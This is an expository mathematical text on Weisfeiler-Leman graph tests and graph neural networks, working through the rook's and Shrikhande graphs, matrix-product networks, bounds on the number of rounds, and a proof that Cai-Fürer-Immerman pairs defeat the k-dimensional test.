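For example, Döring and Neuen mention a theorem that 3-WL identifies every planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. They use the numbering of graph theory, so their 3-WL is 3-FWL, or 4-WL in most machine-learning papers.

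Defining the tests by counting homomorphisms avoids the numbering problem. A homomorphism from a pattern graph $F$ to a graph $G$ is a map from the vertices of $F$ to those of $G$ that takes every edge to an edge. In *Transfer of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence under graph operations*, Kunisky and Sawczuk (2026) define the tests so that $k$-FWL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every pattern of treewidth at most $k$ has equally many homomorphisms into both. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, a cycle has treewidth 2, and the complete graph on four vertices, in which every two vertices are joined, has treewidth 3.

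Since cycles have treewidth 2, 2-FWL also separates the two pairs of molecules on which colour refinement failed. Bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings, and a five-cycle maps onto each in ten ways, which gives 20 homomorphisms. Decalin has none, because all its rings have even length. The five-cycle also separates dodecahedrane, whose twelve faces are pentagons, from decaprismane, which has only even rings.

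### Sixteen vertices, six neighbours, two in common

Pairs of graphs that 2-FWL cannot distinguish have to be more regular. In a strongly regular graph, all vertices have the same degree, and the number of common neighbours of two vertices depends only on whether they are adjacent. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph are both strongly regular, with the same number of vertices, the same degree and the same common-neighbour counts.

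The vertices of the 4×4 rook's graph are the 16 squares of a 4×4 chessboard. Two squares are neighbours if they share a row or a column, so that a rook could move from one to the other. Each square has three neighbours in its row and three in its column. Two squares in the same row have the other two squares of that row as common neighbours. If two squares share neither a row nor a column, their common neighbours are the two squares where the row of one meets the column of the other.

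The Shrikhande graph has the same 16 squares, but the board wraps around, so that leaving it on the right leads back in on the left, and likewise at the top and bottom. With coordinates $(a, b)$ counted modulo 4, the neighbours of a square are those it reaches by one of the six steps

$$\pm(1,0), \qquad \pm(0,1), \qquad \pm(1,1).$$

Every vertex again has six neighbours, and every two vertices have exactly two neighbours in common. For instance, the squares (0, 0) and (2, 1) share the neighbours (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squares (0, 0) and (2, 0) share (1, 0) and (3, 0), where (3, 0) is a neighbour of (0, 0) because of the wrapping.

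These numbers determine what 2-FWL does. For each pair $(v, w)$, it groups the 16 vertices $x$ by the starting colours of $(v, x)$ and $(x, w)$.

| Colours of the two legs | $v = w$ | $v$, $w$ adjacent | $v$, $w$ distinct, not adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = v$ or $x = w$ | (2,2) once | (2,1) and (1,2), once each | (2,0) and (0,2), once each |
| (1,1): neighbour of both | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,0): neighbour of $v$ only | 0 | 3 | 4 |
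| (0,1): neighbour of $w$ only | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (0,0): neighbour of neither | 9 | 6 | 4 |

In the middle column, $v$ and $w$ are adjacent. Of the six neighbours of $v$, one is $w$ itself and two are shared with $w$, which leaves three. The same holds for $w$, and the remaining six vertices are neighbours of neither. These counts depend only on the number of vertices, the degree and the number of common neighbours, so the whole table is valid for both graphs. The first round does not split any of the three classes of pairs, so the colouring is stable from the start. Both graphs have 16 pairs of the first kind, 96 of the second and 144 of the third, so the test cannot tell the graphs apart.

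The argument works for any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. Brendan McKay and Edward Spence counted 32,548 non-isomorphic strongly regular graphs with 36 vertices, degree 15 and six common neighbours for every pair, and 2-FWL gives the same result on all of them. Such graphs are exceptions, however. According to Döring and Neuen, 2-FWL identifies almost all regular graphs, even though colour refinement cannot distinguish any two with the same size and degree.

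### Four mutual neighbours

The difference between the two graphs appears among the six neighbours of a single vertex. In the rook's graph, the three neighbours in the same row are all joined to one another, and so are the three in the same column, but no edge links the two groups. The neighbours form two triangles. In the Shrikhande graph, the neighbours of (0, 0) form a ring:

$$(1,0),\ (1,1),\ (0,1),\ (3,0),\ (3,3),\ (0,3),\ \text{and back to } (1,0).$$

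Each neighbour differs from the next by one of the six allowed steps, and no other two are adjacent, so the neighbours form a hexagon. In the rook's graph, the neighbours of a vertex form two separate triangles. These two neighbourhoods are the same pair of graphs that colour refinement failed to distinguish.

A vertex and a triangle among its neighbours form a set of four mutually adjacent vertices. The rook's graph has eight such sets, its four rows and four columns. The Shrikhande graph has none, because the neighbours of each vertex form a hexagon, which contains no triangle. The graphs are therefore not isomorphic. The complete graph on four vertices has 8 × 24 = 192 homomorphisms into the rook's graph and none into the Shrikhande graph. Its treewidth is 3, so this difference is consistent with 2-FWL failing to distinguish the two graphs. Triangles have treewidth 2, and each graph contains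 32 of them.

The next test up, 3-FWL, distinguishes the two graphs in one round. For a triple of mutually adjacent vertices and a fourth vertex $x$, it looks at the three triples formed by replacing one of the entries with $x$. These are all triangles exactly when $x$ is adjacent to all three original vertices. Every triangle in the rook's graph has one such $x$, and no triangle in the Shrikhande graph does. 4-WL distinguishes the graphs before the first round, because the starting colour of a 4-tuple already records whether its entries are mutually adjacent.

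The test on pairs can also separate the two graphs if it is run on their line graphs. The line graph of $G$ has one vertex for every edge of $G$, and two of these vertices are neighbours if the edges share an endpoint. If two edges $ab$ and $cd$ have no common endpoint, their common neighbours in the line graph are whichever of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ are edges of $G$. There are four of them exactly when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are mutually adjacent, which happens in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph. One round of 2-FWL counts common neighbours, so it separates the two line graphs.

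Kunisky and Sawczuk determine how much this trick can gain. For every $k \ge 2$, if $(2k+1)$-FWL cannot distinguish two graphs, then $k$-FWL cannot distinguish their line graphs, and $2k+1$ is the smallest number with this property. Some pairs that 4-FWL cannot distinguish therefore have line graphs that 2-FWL can. If colour refinement fails on two graphs, it also fails on their line graphs, so a message-passing network cannot distinguish more graphs by taking the line graph as its input.

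### Networks on sets of vertices

The first networks modelled on these tests came from *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, the same 2018 paper that proved the upper bound for message passing. Its $k$-GNN attaches a state to every set $S$ of $k$ vertices. The state starts out as a code for the isomorphism type of the graph that $S$ spans. For triples there are four types if the vertices have no features, since three vertices can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 edges between them. Two sets are neighbours if they share all but one vertex, and the update is ordinary message passing on these sets:

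$$h_S^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_S^{(t-1)} + W_2 \sum_{T \,:\, |S \cap T| = k-1} h_T^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

Using sets instead of ordered tuples divides the number of states by almost $k!$ but loses some distinguishing power. The network is no stronger than $k$-WL in the machine-learning numbering. With pairs, it is therefore no stronger than ordinary message passing, and with triples it still cannot distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

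The paper also introduced a local version that needs less computation, in which $T$ counts as a neighbour of $S$ only if the vertex that leaves and the vertex that enters are adjacent. In a sparse graph this removes most of the terms in the sum. It also adds information, because $k$-WL does not use the adjacency of the two exchanged vertices. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are adjacent, exchanging $v$ for its other neighbour gives another adjacent pair in a triangle but a non-adjacent pair in the hexagon. The local network on pairs therefore separates the two triangles from the hexagon, which the full version cannot do.

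The experiments in the paper used a hierarchy so that information learned about smaller sets of vertices could be used for larger ones. A message-passing network first computed states for single vertices. These became part of the starting states for pairs, and the resulting pair states became part of the starting states for triples.

### Matrix multiplication as a round of 2-FWL

Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues found a way to reach the power of 3-WL without storing triples. Their *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (2019) keeps a vector of features for every ordered pair of vertices. The features form a stack of $n \times n$ matrices, one for each entry of the vector, and each matrix is called a channel. At the start, one channel is the adjacency matrix and the others hold the vertex features on their diagonals. Each layer does the following:

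1. Apply two small perceptrons to the feature vector of every pair separately. This gives two new stacks of matrices, $Y$ and $Z$.
2. Multiply each matrix in $Y$ by the corresponding matrix in $Z$.
3. Attach the products to the old features, after passing these through a third perceptron.

A matrix product is a sum over detours,

$$(YZ)_{vw} = \sum_{x \in V} Y_{vx} Z_{xw},$$

and this is the pattern of the update rule for 2-FWL. What remains is to choose $Y$ and $Z$ so that the sum determines the whole multiset of colour pairs. The digit code for multisets does this. Suppose the colours are 0, 1 and 2, and let $N$ be larger than the number of vertices. The first perceptron replaces colour $a$ by $N^{-3a}$, and the second replaces colour $b$ by $N^{-b}$. A detour with colours $(a, b)$ then contributes $N^{-(3a+b)}$ to the sum. The nine possible pairs of colours give nine different exponents,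 so the digits of the sum in base $N$ show how often each pair occurs. Maron and colleagues use another code, based on sums of products of powers, which also covers features that vary continuously.

The network can't exceed 3-WL either. The new features of $(v, w)$ depend only on its old features and on the multiset of feature pairs along the detours, so the induction that bounded message passing by colour refinement carries over to pairs. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph make the limit concrete. Let $I$ be the identity matrix and $J$ the matrix with a 1 in every position. The adjacency matrices of both graphs satisfy

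$$A^2 = 4I + 2J,$$

because each diagonal entry of $A^2$ is the degree, 6, and every other entry is the number of common neighbours, 2. Without vertex features, every channel therefore stays a weighted sum of $I$, $A$ and $J$, however many layers the network has. The weights are the same for both graphs, and so is the final output.

Maron and colleagues also studied networks that apply linear equivariant maps to arrays indexed by $k$-tuples, and proved that these networks can match $k$-WL. The theorems on universality also involve such networks.

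### Time and memory

For a fixed $k$, both versions of the test store $n^k$ colours. A round of $k$-FWL takes about $n^{k+1}$ steps, since it checks $n$ replacements for every tuple. With 1,000 vertices, 2-FWL stores a million colours and checks a billion replacements in each round. 3-FWL stores a billion colours and checks a trillion replacements.

Running all the rounds one after another like this would be wasteful. *The k-Dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Immerman and Sengupta, 2019) gives an optimised version that runs all of $k$-FWL in $O(n^{k+1} \log n)$ time. For 2-FWL on a graph with 1,000 vertices, this is on the order of $10^{10}$ steps, ignoring constant factors.

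Networks have no such shortcut and compute every layer in full. The table lists the resources one layer requires, with memory calculated for a single channel at four bytes per number.

| Network | States | Memory for $n$ = 1,000 | Time per layer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing, $m$ edges | $n$ | 4 kB | $n + m$ | 1-WL |
| Matrix products on pairs | $n^2$ | 4 MB | $n^3$ | 3-WL |
| Sets of three, all neighbours | about $n^3/6$ | 665 MB | $n^3$ | at most 3-WL |
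| Ordered triples, 3-WL rule | $n^3$ | 4 GB | $n^3$ | 3-WL |

The time for triples is $n^3$ rather than $n^4$ because many tuples can share a sum. The multiset obtained by replacing the first entry of $(u, v, w)$ does not depend on $u$, so the network computes it only once for each $v$ and $w$. The main advantage of Maron and colleagues' network is therefore that it saves memory. With 64 channels, one layer occupies 256 MB for pairs and 256 GB for ordered triples, and training normally has to keep every layer's results until it has computed the gradients.

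Whether these computational requirements matter depends on the data. The molecules in QM9 have at most 29 atoms, so they have at most 841 pairs and 24,389 triples. The citation network Cora has 2,708 papers, which give 7.3 million pairs and almost 20 billion triples. Message passing on Cora takes little computation because the network has few edges, but a network on pairs does not benefit from this, because it stores a feature vector for every pair of papers, linked or not.

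In theory, multiplying matrices takes less than cubic time. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. The standard routines on graphics processors still use the cubic method, which suits the hardware.

### How many rounds the tests need

Each layer of the network on pairs corresponds to one round of 2-FWL, so a network may need as many layers as 2-FWL needs rounds. The counting argument that limits colour refinement to $n - 1$ rounds gives a limit of $n^2 - 1$ for pairs, since there are $n^2$ of them. Döring and Neuen proved that 2-FWL stabilises after at most $5(n-1)$ rounds, which for 1,000 vertices is 4,995 rather than 999,999. The best earlier bound, from 2019, was of order $n \log n$. Martin Fürer had shown in 2001 that some graphs need a number of rounds proportional to $n$, so only the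 constant factor remains open.

The proof uses the same link between detours and matrix products. For every colour $c$, let $M_c$ be the matrix with a 1 at each pair of colour $c$ and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of $M_a M_b$ at $(v, w)$ counts the detours from $v$ to $w$ with colours $a$ and $b$. The next round's colours determine these counts, so each product of two matrices from one round is a weighted sum of the next round's matrices. After two rounds the weighted sums include products of four matrices, after three rounds products of eight, and so on.

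If sums and products of the matrices can produce every $n \times n$ matrix, then by a theorem of Azaria Paz, products of at most $n^2/2$ factors are enough. The length doubles each round, so the process ends within about $2 \log_2 n$ rounds. Progress can be slow only while the matrices remain inside a smaller collection that is closed under sums and products. After a change of coordinates, the matrices in such a collection have separate blocks along the diagonal, whose sizes add up to at most $n$. Each block is a smaller instance of the same problem, so the bound follows by induction. When one block takes up more than half of the matrix, the induction needs a sharper estimate, because otherwise the argument would give only the older bound of $n \log n$.

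The doubling also explains why the test on pairs is often much faster than its worst case. After $t$ rounds, the colour of $(v, w)$ determines the number of walks of length $2^t$ from $v$ to $w$, whereas $t$ rounds of message passing reach only $t$ steps. Döring and Neuen report that, for a suitable constant $k$, a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ is enough to identify planar graphs and graphs of bounded treewidth.

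For larger tuples the range is wider. Döring and Neuen's upper bound for $k$-FWL with $k \ge 3$ is

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^{k-1}}{(k-2)!} + n^{k-2}\right).$$

Grohe, Lichter and colleagues (2023) proved in *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* that $k$-FWL needs at least order $n^{k/2}$ rounds on some graphs. The worst-case number of rounds for 3-FWL is therefore between $n^{1.5}$ and $n^2$, up to constant factors.

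Using larger tuples does not always save many rounds. *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) proves that for $1 \le c \le k-1$ and all large enough $n$, there are pairs of $n$-vertex graphs that $k$-FWL distinguishes but on which even $(k+c-1)$-FWL needs at least on the order of $n^{k/(c+1)}$ rounds. For example, with $k = 3$ and $c = 2$, 3-FWL distinguishes the graphs, but even 4-FWL needs at least on the order of $n$ rounds.

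Parallel hardware can process all tuples of one round at once, but the rounds must run one after another. The survey by Morris and colleagues cites a 1999 theorem of Grohe that, for every fixed $k$, deciding whether $k$-FWL distinguishes two graphs is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If a parallel algorithm with polynomially many processors could decide this in time polynomial in $\log n$, every problem solvable in polynomial time could be solved that way too, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

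No fixed $k$ gives a complete test. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph are a CFI pair built from the complete graph on four vertices, and for every $k \geq 3$ some larger base graph gives a pair that $k$-FWL cannot distinguish.

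## The Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs: construction and proof

A CFI pair consists of two non-isomorphic graphs built from one connected graph, called the base graph. The two look alike in every small region, and the harder the base graph is to break apart, the larger $k$ must be for $k$-FWL to distinguish them. *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* (Cai, Fürer and Immerman, 1992) introduced such pairs to settle a question in logic. Most later work uses a more compact version of the construction, and the definition and proof below follow *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width* (Neuen, 2023).

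### Building a pair

Let $B$ be the base graph, and let $E(v)$ be the set of edges at a base vertex $v$. For each base vertex $v$, the untwisted graph has a group of vertices $(v, S)$, one for every subset $S$ of $E(v)$ with an even number of edges. Two vertices $(v, S)$ and $(u, T)$ are neighbours if $uv$ is an edge of $B$ and either both $S$ and $T$ contain $uv$ or neither does. There are no edges inside a group.

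The twisted graph is built the same way, except that at one base vertex the sets $S$ have an odd number of edges. The $d$ edges at a base vertex have $2^{d-1}$ subsets of even size and $2^{d-1}$ of odd size, so the two graphs have equally many vertices.

If the base graph is a triangle with vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$, each base vertex has two edges, so its even subsets are the empty set and the full set. The three vertices with empty sets agree on every edge and form a triangle, and so do the three with full sets. An empty set and a full set never agree on an edge, so the untwisted graph consists of two separate triangles.

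Now twist at $a$, where the sets become $\{ab\}$ and $\{ac\}$. The vertex $(a, \{ab\})$ agrees with the full set at $b$ and with the empty set at $c$. For $(a, \{ac\})$ it is the other way round. Between $b$ and $c$ nothing has changed. Following the edges gives

$$(a,\{ab\}),\ (b,\text{full}),\ (c,\text{full}),\ (a,\{ac\}),\ (b,\varnothing),\ (c,\varnothing),\ \text{and back to } (a,\{ab\}),$$

which is a hexagon.

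We can also build the twisted graph by twisting an edge instead of a vertex. In the untwisted graph, we choose a base edge $uv$ and make vertices in the groups of $u$ and $v$ neighbours when they disagree on $uv$, rather than when they agree. We then rename the vertices at $u$ by adding $uv$ to each set that lacks it and removing it from the others. This turns the even sets at $u$ into odd ones and restores the ordinary rule, so the result is the twisted graph.

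The 1992 version twists an edge and has extra vertices to represent the edges. A base vertex with $d$ edges becomes $2^{d-1}$ middle vertices, one for each even-sized set $S$ of those edges, and a pair of outer vertices $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each edge $i$. The middle vertex for $S$ is joined to $a_i$ if $i$ is in $S$ and to $b_i$ otherwise. Along each base edge, the $a$ at one end is joined to the $a$ at the other, and the $b$ to the $b$. The twist changes this on one edge, where each $a$ is joined to the $b$ at the other end. With a triangle as the base, the untwisted graph is two nine-cycles and the twisted graph is an 18-cycle. A base vertex of degree three becomes ten vertices, compared with four in the compact version, but each of the ten has only three neighbours. In the compact version, each vertex has six neighbours if all base vertices have degree three.

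### The complete graph on four vertices

If the base is the complete graph on four vertices, each base vertex has three edges and therefore four even subsets, the empty set and the three pairs. Both graphs therefore have 16 vertices, in four groups of four. Each vertex $(v, S)$ has two neighbours in each of the other three groups, because two of the four sets there agree with $S$ on the connecting edge, so every vertex has degree 6.

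Any two vertices also have exactly two common neighbours. If they belong to the same group, their sets differ on two of the three edges and agree on the third. Their common neighbours are the two vertices at the other end of the third edge whose sets agree with theirs on that edge. If they belong to different groups, each of the two remaining groups contributes one common neighbour. Its set must agree with the first vertex on one edge and with the second vertex on another, and the parity rule then determines whether it contains the third edge. The count is the same whether the sets in a group are even or odd, so it holds for both graphs. These are the parameters of the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.

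We can show that the untwisted graph is the rook's graph by finding its sets of four mutually adjacent vertices. Each must contain one vertex from each group, and the sets $S$ of these four vertices must agree on all six base edges, so together they describe a single set $F$ of base edges with an even number of edges at every base vertex. The eight possibilities for $F$ are the empty set, the three cycles of length four, and the four triangles.

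We call the four mutually adjacent vertices a row if $F$ is empty or a four-cycle, and a column if $F$ is a triangle. Two rows differ at every base vertex, so they share no vertex, and the same holds for two columns. A row and a column differ on the edges of a triangle, so they agree only at the base vertex outside it and share exactly one vertex. The 16 vertices therefore correspond to the squares of a 4×4 board. Each square has three neighbours in its row and three in its column, which accounts for all six of its neighbours.

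In the Shrikhande graph, each square has coordinates $(2p+i,\ 2q+j)$, where $p$, $q$, $i$ and $j$ are 0 or 1. The values of $i$ and $j$ show which coordinates are odd and divide the 16 squares into four groups of four. Each of the six steps $\pm(1,0)$, $\pm(0,1)$ and $\pm(1,1)$ leads to a different group. The steps between groups follow these rules.

| Groups, by parity of the two coordinates | Squares are neighbours if |
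|---|---|
| even-even and odd-even | $q$ is equal |
| even-even and even-odd | $p$ is equal |
| even-even and odd-odd | $p+q$ has equal parity |
| odd-even and odd-odd | $p$ is equal |
| even-odd and odd-odd | $q$ is equal |
| odd-even and even-odd | $p+q$ has different parity |

Each square appears in three of these rules, one with $p$, one with $q$ and one with the parity of $p+q$. The number of ones among these three values is always even, so the values describe an even subset of three edges. The first five rules require agreement and the sixth requires disagreement, so the Shrikhande graph is the untwisted graph with one edge twisted.

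### Why the two graphs are not isomorphic

In the untwisted graph, we can pick one vertex from every group so that the picks in neighbouring groups are always adjacent, for example by picking every $(v, \varnothing)$. No such choice exists in the twisted graph. Adjacent picks agree on the edge between their groups, so every base edge lies in the picked sets at both of its ends or in neither. The sizes of the picked sets therefore add up to an even number. But in the twisted graph exactly one of these sets has odd size, so the total is odd, a contradiction.

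This rules out any isomorphism that takes each group to the matching group. That was enough for Cai and colleagues, because they gave the groups different colours. Without colours, an isomorphism might not take each group to the matching one. Roberson (2022), in *Oddomorphisms and homomorphism indistinguishability over graphs of bounded degree*, rules this out by counting homomorphisms.

Let $F$ be any pattern graph. A homomorphism from $F$ to a CFI graph sends each vertex $x$ of $F$ to some $(v, S_x)$. If we forget the sets, what remains is a homomorphism $\varphi$ from $F$ to the base graph. Now fix $\varphi$ and count the ways of putting the sets back. For each $x$ and each base edge $e$ at $\varphi(x)$, let $s_{x,e}$ be 1 if $e$ is in $S_x$ and 0 if it is not. The conditions are

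$$\sum_{e \ni \varphi(x)} s_{x,e} = t_{\varphi(x)} \ \text{ for every vertex } x, \qquad s_{x,e} = s_{y,e} \ \text{ for every edge } xy \text{ of } F, \text{ with } e = \varphi(x)\varphi(y),$$

where $t_v$ is 1 at the twisted base vertex and 0 elsewhere. All sums are modulo 2, so this is a system of linear equations over the two elements 0 and 1.

For the untwisted graph, every $t_v$ is 0, so setting all the unknowns to 0 gives a solution. The system for the twisted graph has the same left-hand sides, so by linearity it has either no solutions or exactly as many as the untwisted system. Therefore no pattern has more homomorphisms into the twisted graph than into the untwisted one. If $F$ is the base graph and $\varphi$ is the identity, a solution would be a consistent choice of one vertex per group, which does not exist in the twisted graph. The base graph therefore has strictly more homomorphisms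 into the untwisted graph, so the two graphs are not isomorphic.

The triangle has 12 homomorphisms into the two triangles and 0 into the hexagon. For the complete graph on four vertices, the corresponding counts are 192 and 0, as found earlier. Many other patterns have the same count in the untwisted and twisted graphs. For example, the six-cycle has 132 homomorphisms into each of the two graphs built from the triangle.

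### Counting logic and the pebble game

The usual proof that $k$-FWL cannot separate the pair uses a game that corresponds to a logic, because following the colours of all $k$-tuples round by round soon becomes unmanageable.

The logic $C^m$ extends the counting logic C² from two variables to $m$. A formula may use a variable again once its old value is no longer needed. For example,

$$\exists z\,\big(E(x,z) \wedge \exists x\,(E(z,x) \wedge E(x,y))\big)$$

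states that a walk of three steps leads from $x$ to $y$. The walk passes through up to four vertices, but three variables are enough, because the second $x$ overwrites the first. The same trick makes it possible to state in three variables that any two vertices are at most three steps apart. Cai and colleagues use this to separate a hexagon from two disjoint hexagons. They also prove in general that $k$-FWL distinguishes two graphs exactly when some sentence of $C^{k+1}$ is true in one and false in the other.

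Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play the bijective pebble game on two graphs $G$ and $H$ with the same number of vertices. They have $k+1$ pairs of pebbles, with one pebble in each pair for each graph. Spoiler tries to expose a difference between the graphs, and Duplicator tries to hide it. Each round has three steps in the version that Grohe and colleagues use.

1. Spoiler picks up a pair of pebbles.
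2. Duplicator names a bijection $h$, a one-to-one matching between all vertices of $G$ and all vertices of $H$.
3. Spoiler puts one pebble on a vertex $x$ of $G$ and its partner on $h(x)$.

Spoiler wins as soon as the pebbles show a difference between the graphs, for instance if two pebbles lie on neighbours in $G$ and their partners lie on non-neighbours in $H$. Duplicator wins if this never happens.

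On the two triangles and the hexagon, Duplicator survives with two pairs of pebbles. When Spoiler picks up one pair, the other may still lie on a vertex $v$ of one graph and a vertex $w$ of the other. Duplicator then matches $v$ with $w$, the two neighbours of $v$ with the two neighbours of $w$, and the remaining three vertices with the remaining three. With three pairs, Spoiler wins in three rounds by pebbling the corners of a triangle, because the hexagon has no three mutually adjacent vertices. This agrees with the earlier results that two pairs correspond to colour refinement and three to 2-FWL.

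For $k \ge 2$, the game corresponds directly to the test. Suppose that $k$ pairs of pebbles lie on a tuple in $G$ and a tuple in $H$, and that Spoiler has just picked up the remaining pair. If the two tuples have the same stable colour, then the multisets in the update rule of $k$-FWL are equal. Duplicator can therefore match every $x$ with an $h(x)$ that gives the same $k$ colours when it replaces each entry in turn. Whichever pair Spoiler picks up next, the other $k$ pairs again lie on tuples of equal colour. If the two tuples have different colours, then for every bijection there is some $x$ at which these $k$ colours do not all match. Spoiler puts the pebbles there and then picks up the pair at a position where the colours differ. The remaining pebbles now lie on tuples whose colours already differed in an earlier round of the test. By repeating this, Spoiler eventually reaches a difference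 that is visible in the edges.

### Treewidth and the cops-and-robber game

The important property of the base graph is its treewidth. *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm to Decompose Graphs* (Kiefer and Neuen, 2019) gives the standard definition. A tree decomposition of a graph is a tree in which each node is assigned a set of the graph's vertices, called a bag. Both ends of each edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. A cycle $v_1, \dots, v_n$ has a decomposition with bags $\{v_1, v_i, v_{i+1}\}$ arranged in a line, so its treewidth is at most 2.

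Treewidth can also be described by a game. Some cops and one robber stand on the vertices of a graph. In each turn, one cop takes off in a helicopter and announces a destination. Before the cop lands, the robber may run any distance along the edges, but not through a vertex where another cop is standing. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber. Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved that $k+1$ cops can force a win exactly when the graph has treewidth at most $k$.

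A tree decomposition gives the cops a strategy. They occupy all the vertices of one bag, which confines the robber to one branch of the tree. They then move to the next bag in that branch, while the cops on vertices common to both bags stay in place to block the robber's way back. Three cops cannot catch the robber on the complete graph on four vertices, because the robber stands on the free vertex and, when a cop leaves to land there, runs to the vertex that cop has left. Four cops can, because they occupy every vertex.

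### Moving the twist away from the pebbles

The twist can move. Let $P$ be a path in the base graph from $u$ to $v$, and let $E(P)$ be its set of edges. Consider the map

$$(w, S) \longmapsto \big(w,\ S \,\triangle\, (E(P) \cap E(w))\big),$$

where $\triangle$ means that edges in exactly one of the two sets are kept. At each base vertex on the path, the map adds the path's edges to the sets that lack them and removes them from the sets that have them. Inside the path this affects two edges at a time, so even sets stay even. At each end it affects one edge, so odd sets at $u$ become even and even sets at $v$ become odd. Two sets that agreed on an edge still agree, because the change happens at both ends. The map is therefore an isomorphism from the graph twisted at $u$ to the graph twisted at $v$, and it does not change any group off the path.

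It follows that the choice of twisted vertex makes no difference, and that two twists cancel when moved to the same vertex. The untwisted graph and the graph twisted at $u$ are identical outside the group of $u$, so Spoiler can find the difference only by placing a pebble in that group. Duplicator can therefore try to win by continually moving the twist away from the pebbles.

Suppose that the base graph has treewidth greater than $k$, so that the robber can escape $k+1$ cops forever. Write $G_u$ for the graph twisted at $u$. Duplicator plays the game with $k+1$ pairs of pebbles on the untwisted graph and $G_{u_0}$, while imagining a chase on the base graph. Each pebble in a group corresponds to a cop on that group's base vertex, and Duplicator pretends that the twist is at the robber's position $u$. After every round, Duplicator has an isomorphism $\varphi$ from $G_u$ to $G_{u_0}$ that maps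 each group to itself and each pebbled vertex to its partner. No cop is on $u$, so no pebble is in the group of $u$. The pebbled vertices therefore have the same edges among them in the untwisted graph as in $G_u$, so matching each one to its partner gives a partial isomorphism from the untwisted graph to $G_{u_0}$.

Spoiler now picks up a pair, and Duplicator must name a bijection $h$, which Duplicator builds one group at a time. For the group of a base vertex $v$, Duplicator imagines that the cop in the air is flying to $v$. The robber can then escape from $u$ to some vertex $u' \neq v$ along a path that avoids the cops on the ground. Moving the twist back along this path gives an isomorphism $\psi$ from $G_{u'}$ to $G_u$. Duplicator sets $h(x) = \varphi(\psi(x))$ for each vertex $x$ in the group of $v$. Since $h$ maps each group bijectively onto itself, it is a bijection of the whole graph.

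Spoiler puts the pebbles on some $x$ in the group of $v$ and on $h(x)$. Duplicator then replaces $u$ by $u'$ and $\varphi$ by $\varphi \circ \psi$. The escape path avoided the groups with the other pebbles, so $\psi$ fixes the vertices under those pebbles and they still match. The robber is safe at $u'$, and the next round can begin. The bijection $h$ may use a different escape path for every group, so it is not an isomorphism, but Spoiler can test only one group per round.

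If the treewidth of the base graph exceeds $k$, Duplicator therefore wins the game with $k+1$ pebble pairs, and $k$-FWL cannot distinguish the CFI pair. If the treewidth is at most $k$, $k$-FWL can count homomorphisms from the base graph, and there are more of these into the untwisted graph than into the twisted one. Hence $k$-FWL distinguishes a CFI pair exactly when the base graph has treewidth at most $k$.

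| Base graph | Treewidth | Vertices in each CFI graph | Strongest test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 6 | 1-FWL |
| Complete graph on 4 vertices | 3 | 16 | 2-FWL |
| Complete graph on 5 vertices | 4 | 40 | 3-FWL |
| Complete graph on 12 vertices | 11 | 12,288 | 10-FWL |
| 11×11 grid | 11 | 800 | 10-FWL |

Complete base graphs make the construction larger than necessary because the size of a group doubles with every additional edge at its base vertex. A vertex in a grid has at most four edges, so each group has at most eight vertices.

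The same limits hold for networks. Message passing cannot distinguish the two graphs in any CFI pair whose base graph contains a cycle, and the matrix-product network on vertex pairs cannot distinguish them when the base graph has treewidth at least 3. Researchers have since used CFI pairs to rank architectures whose expressive power falls between these tests, and to test trained networks.

Neuen used these pairs to determine exactly which patterns the tests can count. If a connected pattern $F$ has treewidth greater than $k$, then $k$-FWL cannot distinguish the two graphs in the CFI pair built from $F$, although they have different numbers of homomorphisms from $F$. So $k$-FWL determines the homomorphism counts of patterns of treewidth at most $k$ and of no others. Göbel, Goldberg and Roth (2024), in *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Conjunctive Queries*, extended this to database queries.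 They also showed that $k$-FWL determines the number of dominating sets of size $k$ (sets of $k$ vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in the set), while for $k \ge 2$, $(k-1)$-FWL does not.

### The 1992 theorem and its purpose

Cai and colleagues used separators rather than treewidth. By their definition, a separator is a set of vertices whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the graph's vertices. They proved that $C^s$ cannot distinguish the pair if every separator of the base graph has more than $s$ vertices. In their proof, Duplicator keeps the twist inside the largest piece without pebbles, which has more than half of the vertices because $s$ pebbles are too few to form a separator. *Distinguishing Graphs by Counting Homomorphisms from Sparse Graphs* (2026) traces how later papers refined this condition to treewidth.

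In some graphs of degree three, every separator contains at least a fixed fraction of the vertices. Using these as base graphs gives the best-known form of the theorem, which is that for every $n$ there are two non-isomorphic graphs, with a number of vertices proportional to $n$, that no sentence with $n$ variables can distinguish, even with counting. All their vertices have degree three, and each colour occurs at most four times.

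This result disproved several conjectures. Weisfeiler and Leman had asked whether a slowly growing $k$ would be enough for all graphs, and it was still open whether four variables suffice. Earlier results had suggested that a small $k$ might be enough. Peter Cameron and, independently, Ya. Gol'fand had shown that a graph in which the number of common neighbours of any five vertices depends only on the edges among those five must be one of a few simple, highly symmetric kinds. Gary Miller had shown that $k = \log n$ is enough for certain families of strongly regular graphs. Two of Cai, Fürer and Immerman had conjectured that some fixed $k$ would be enough for graphs of bounded degree, which their 1992 construction refutes with graphs of degree three.

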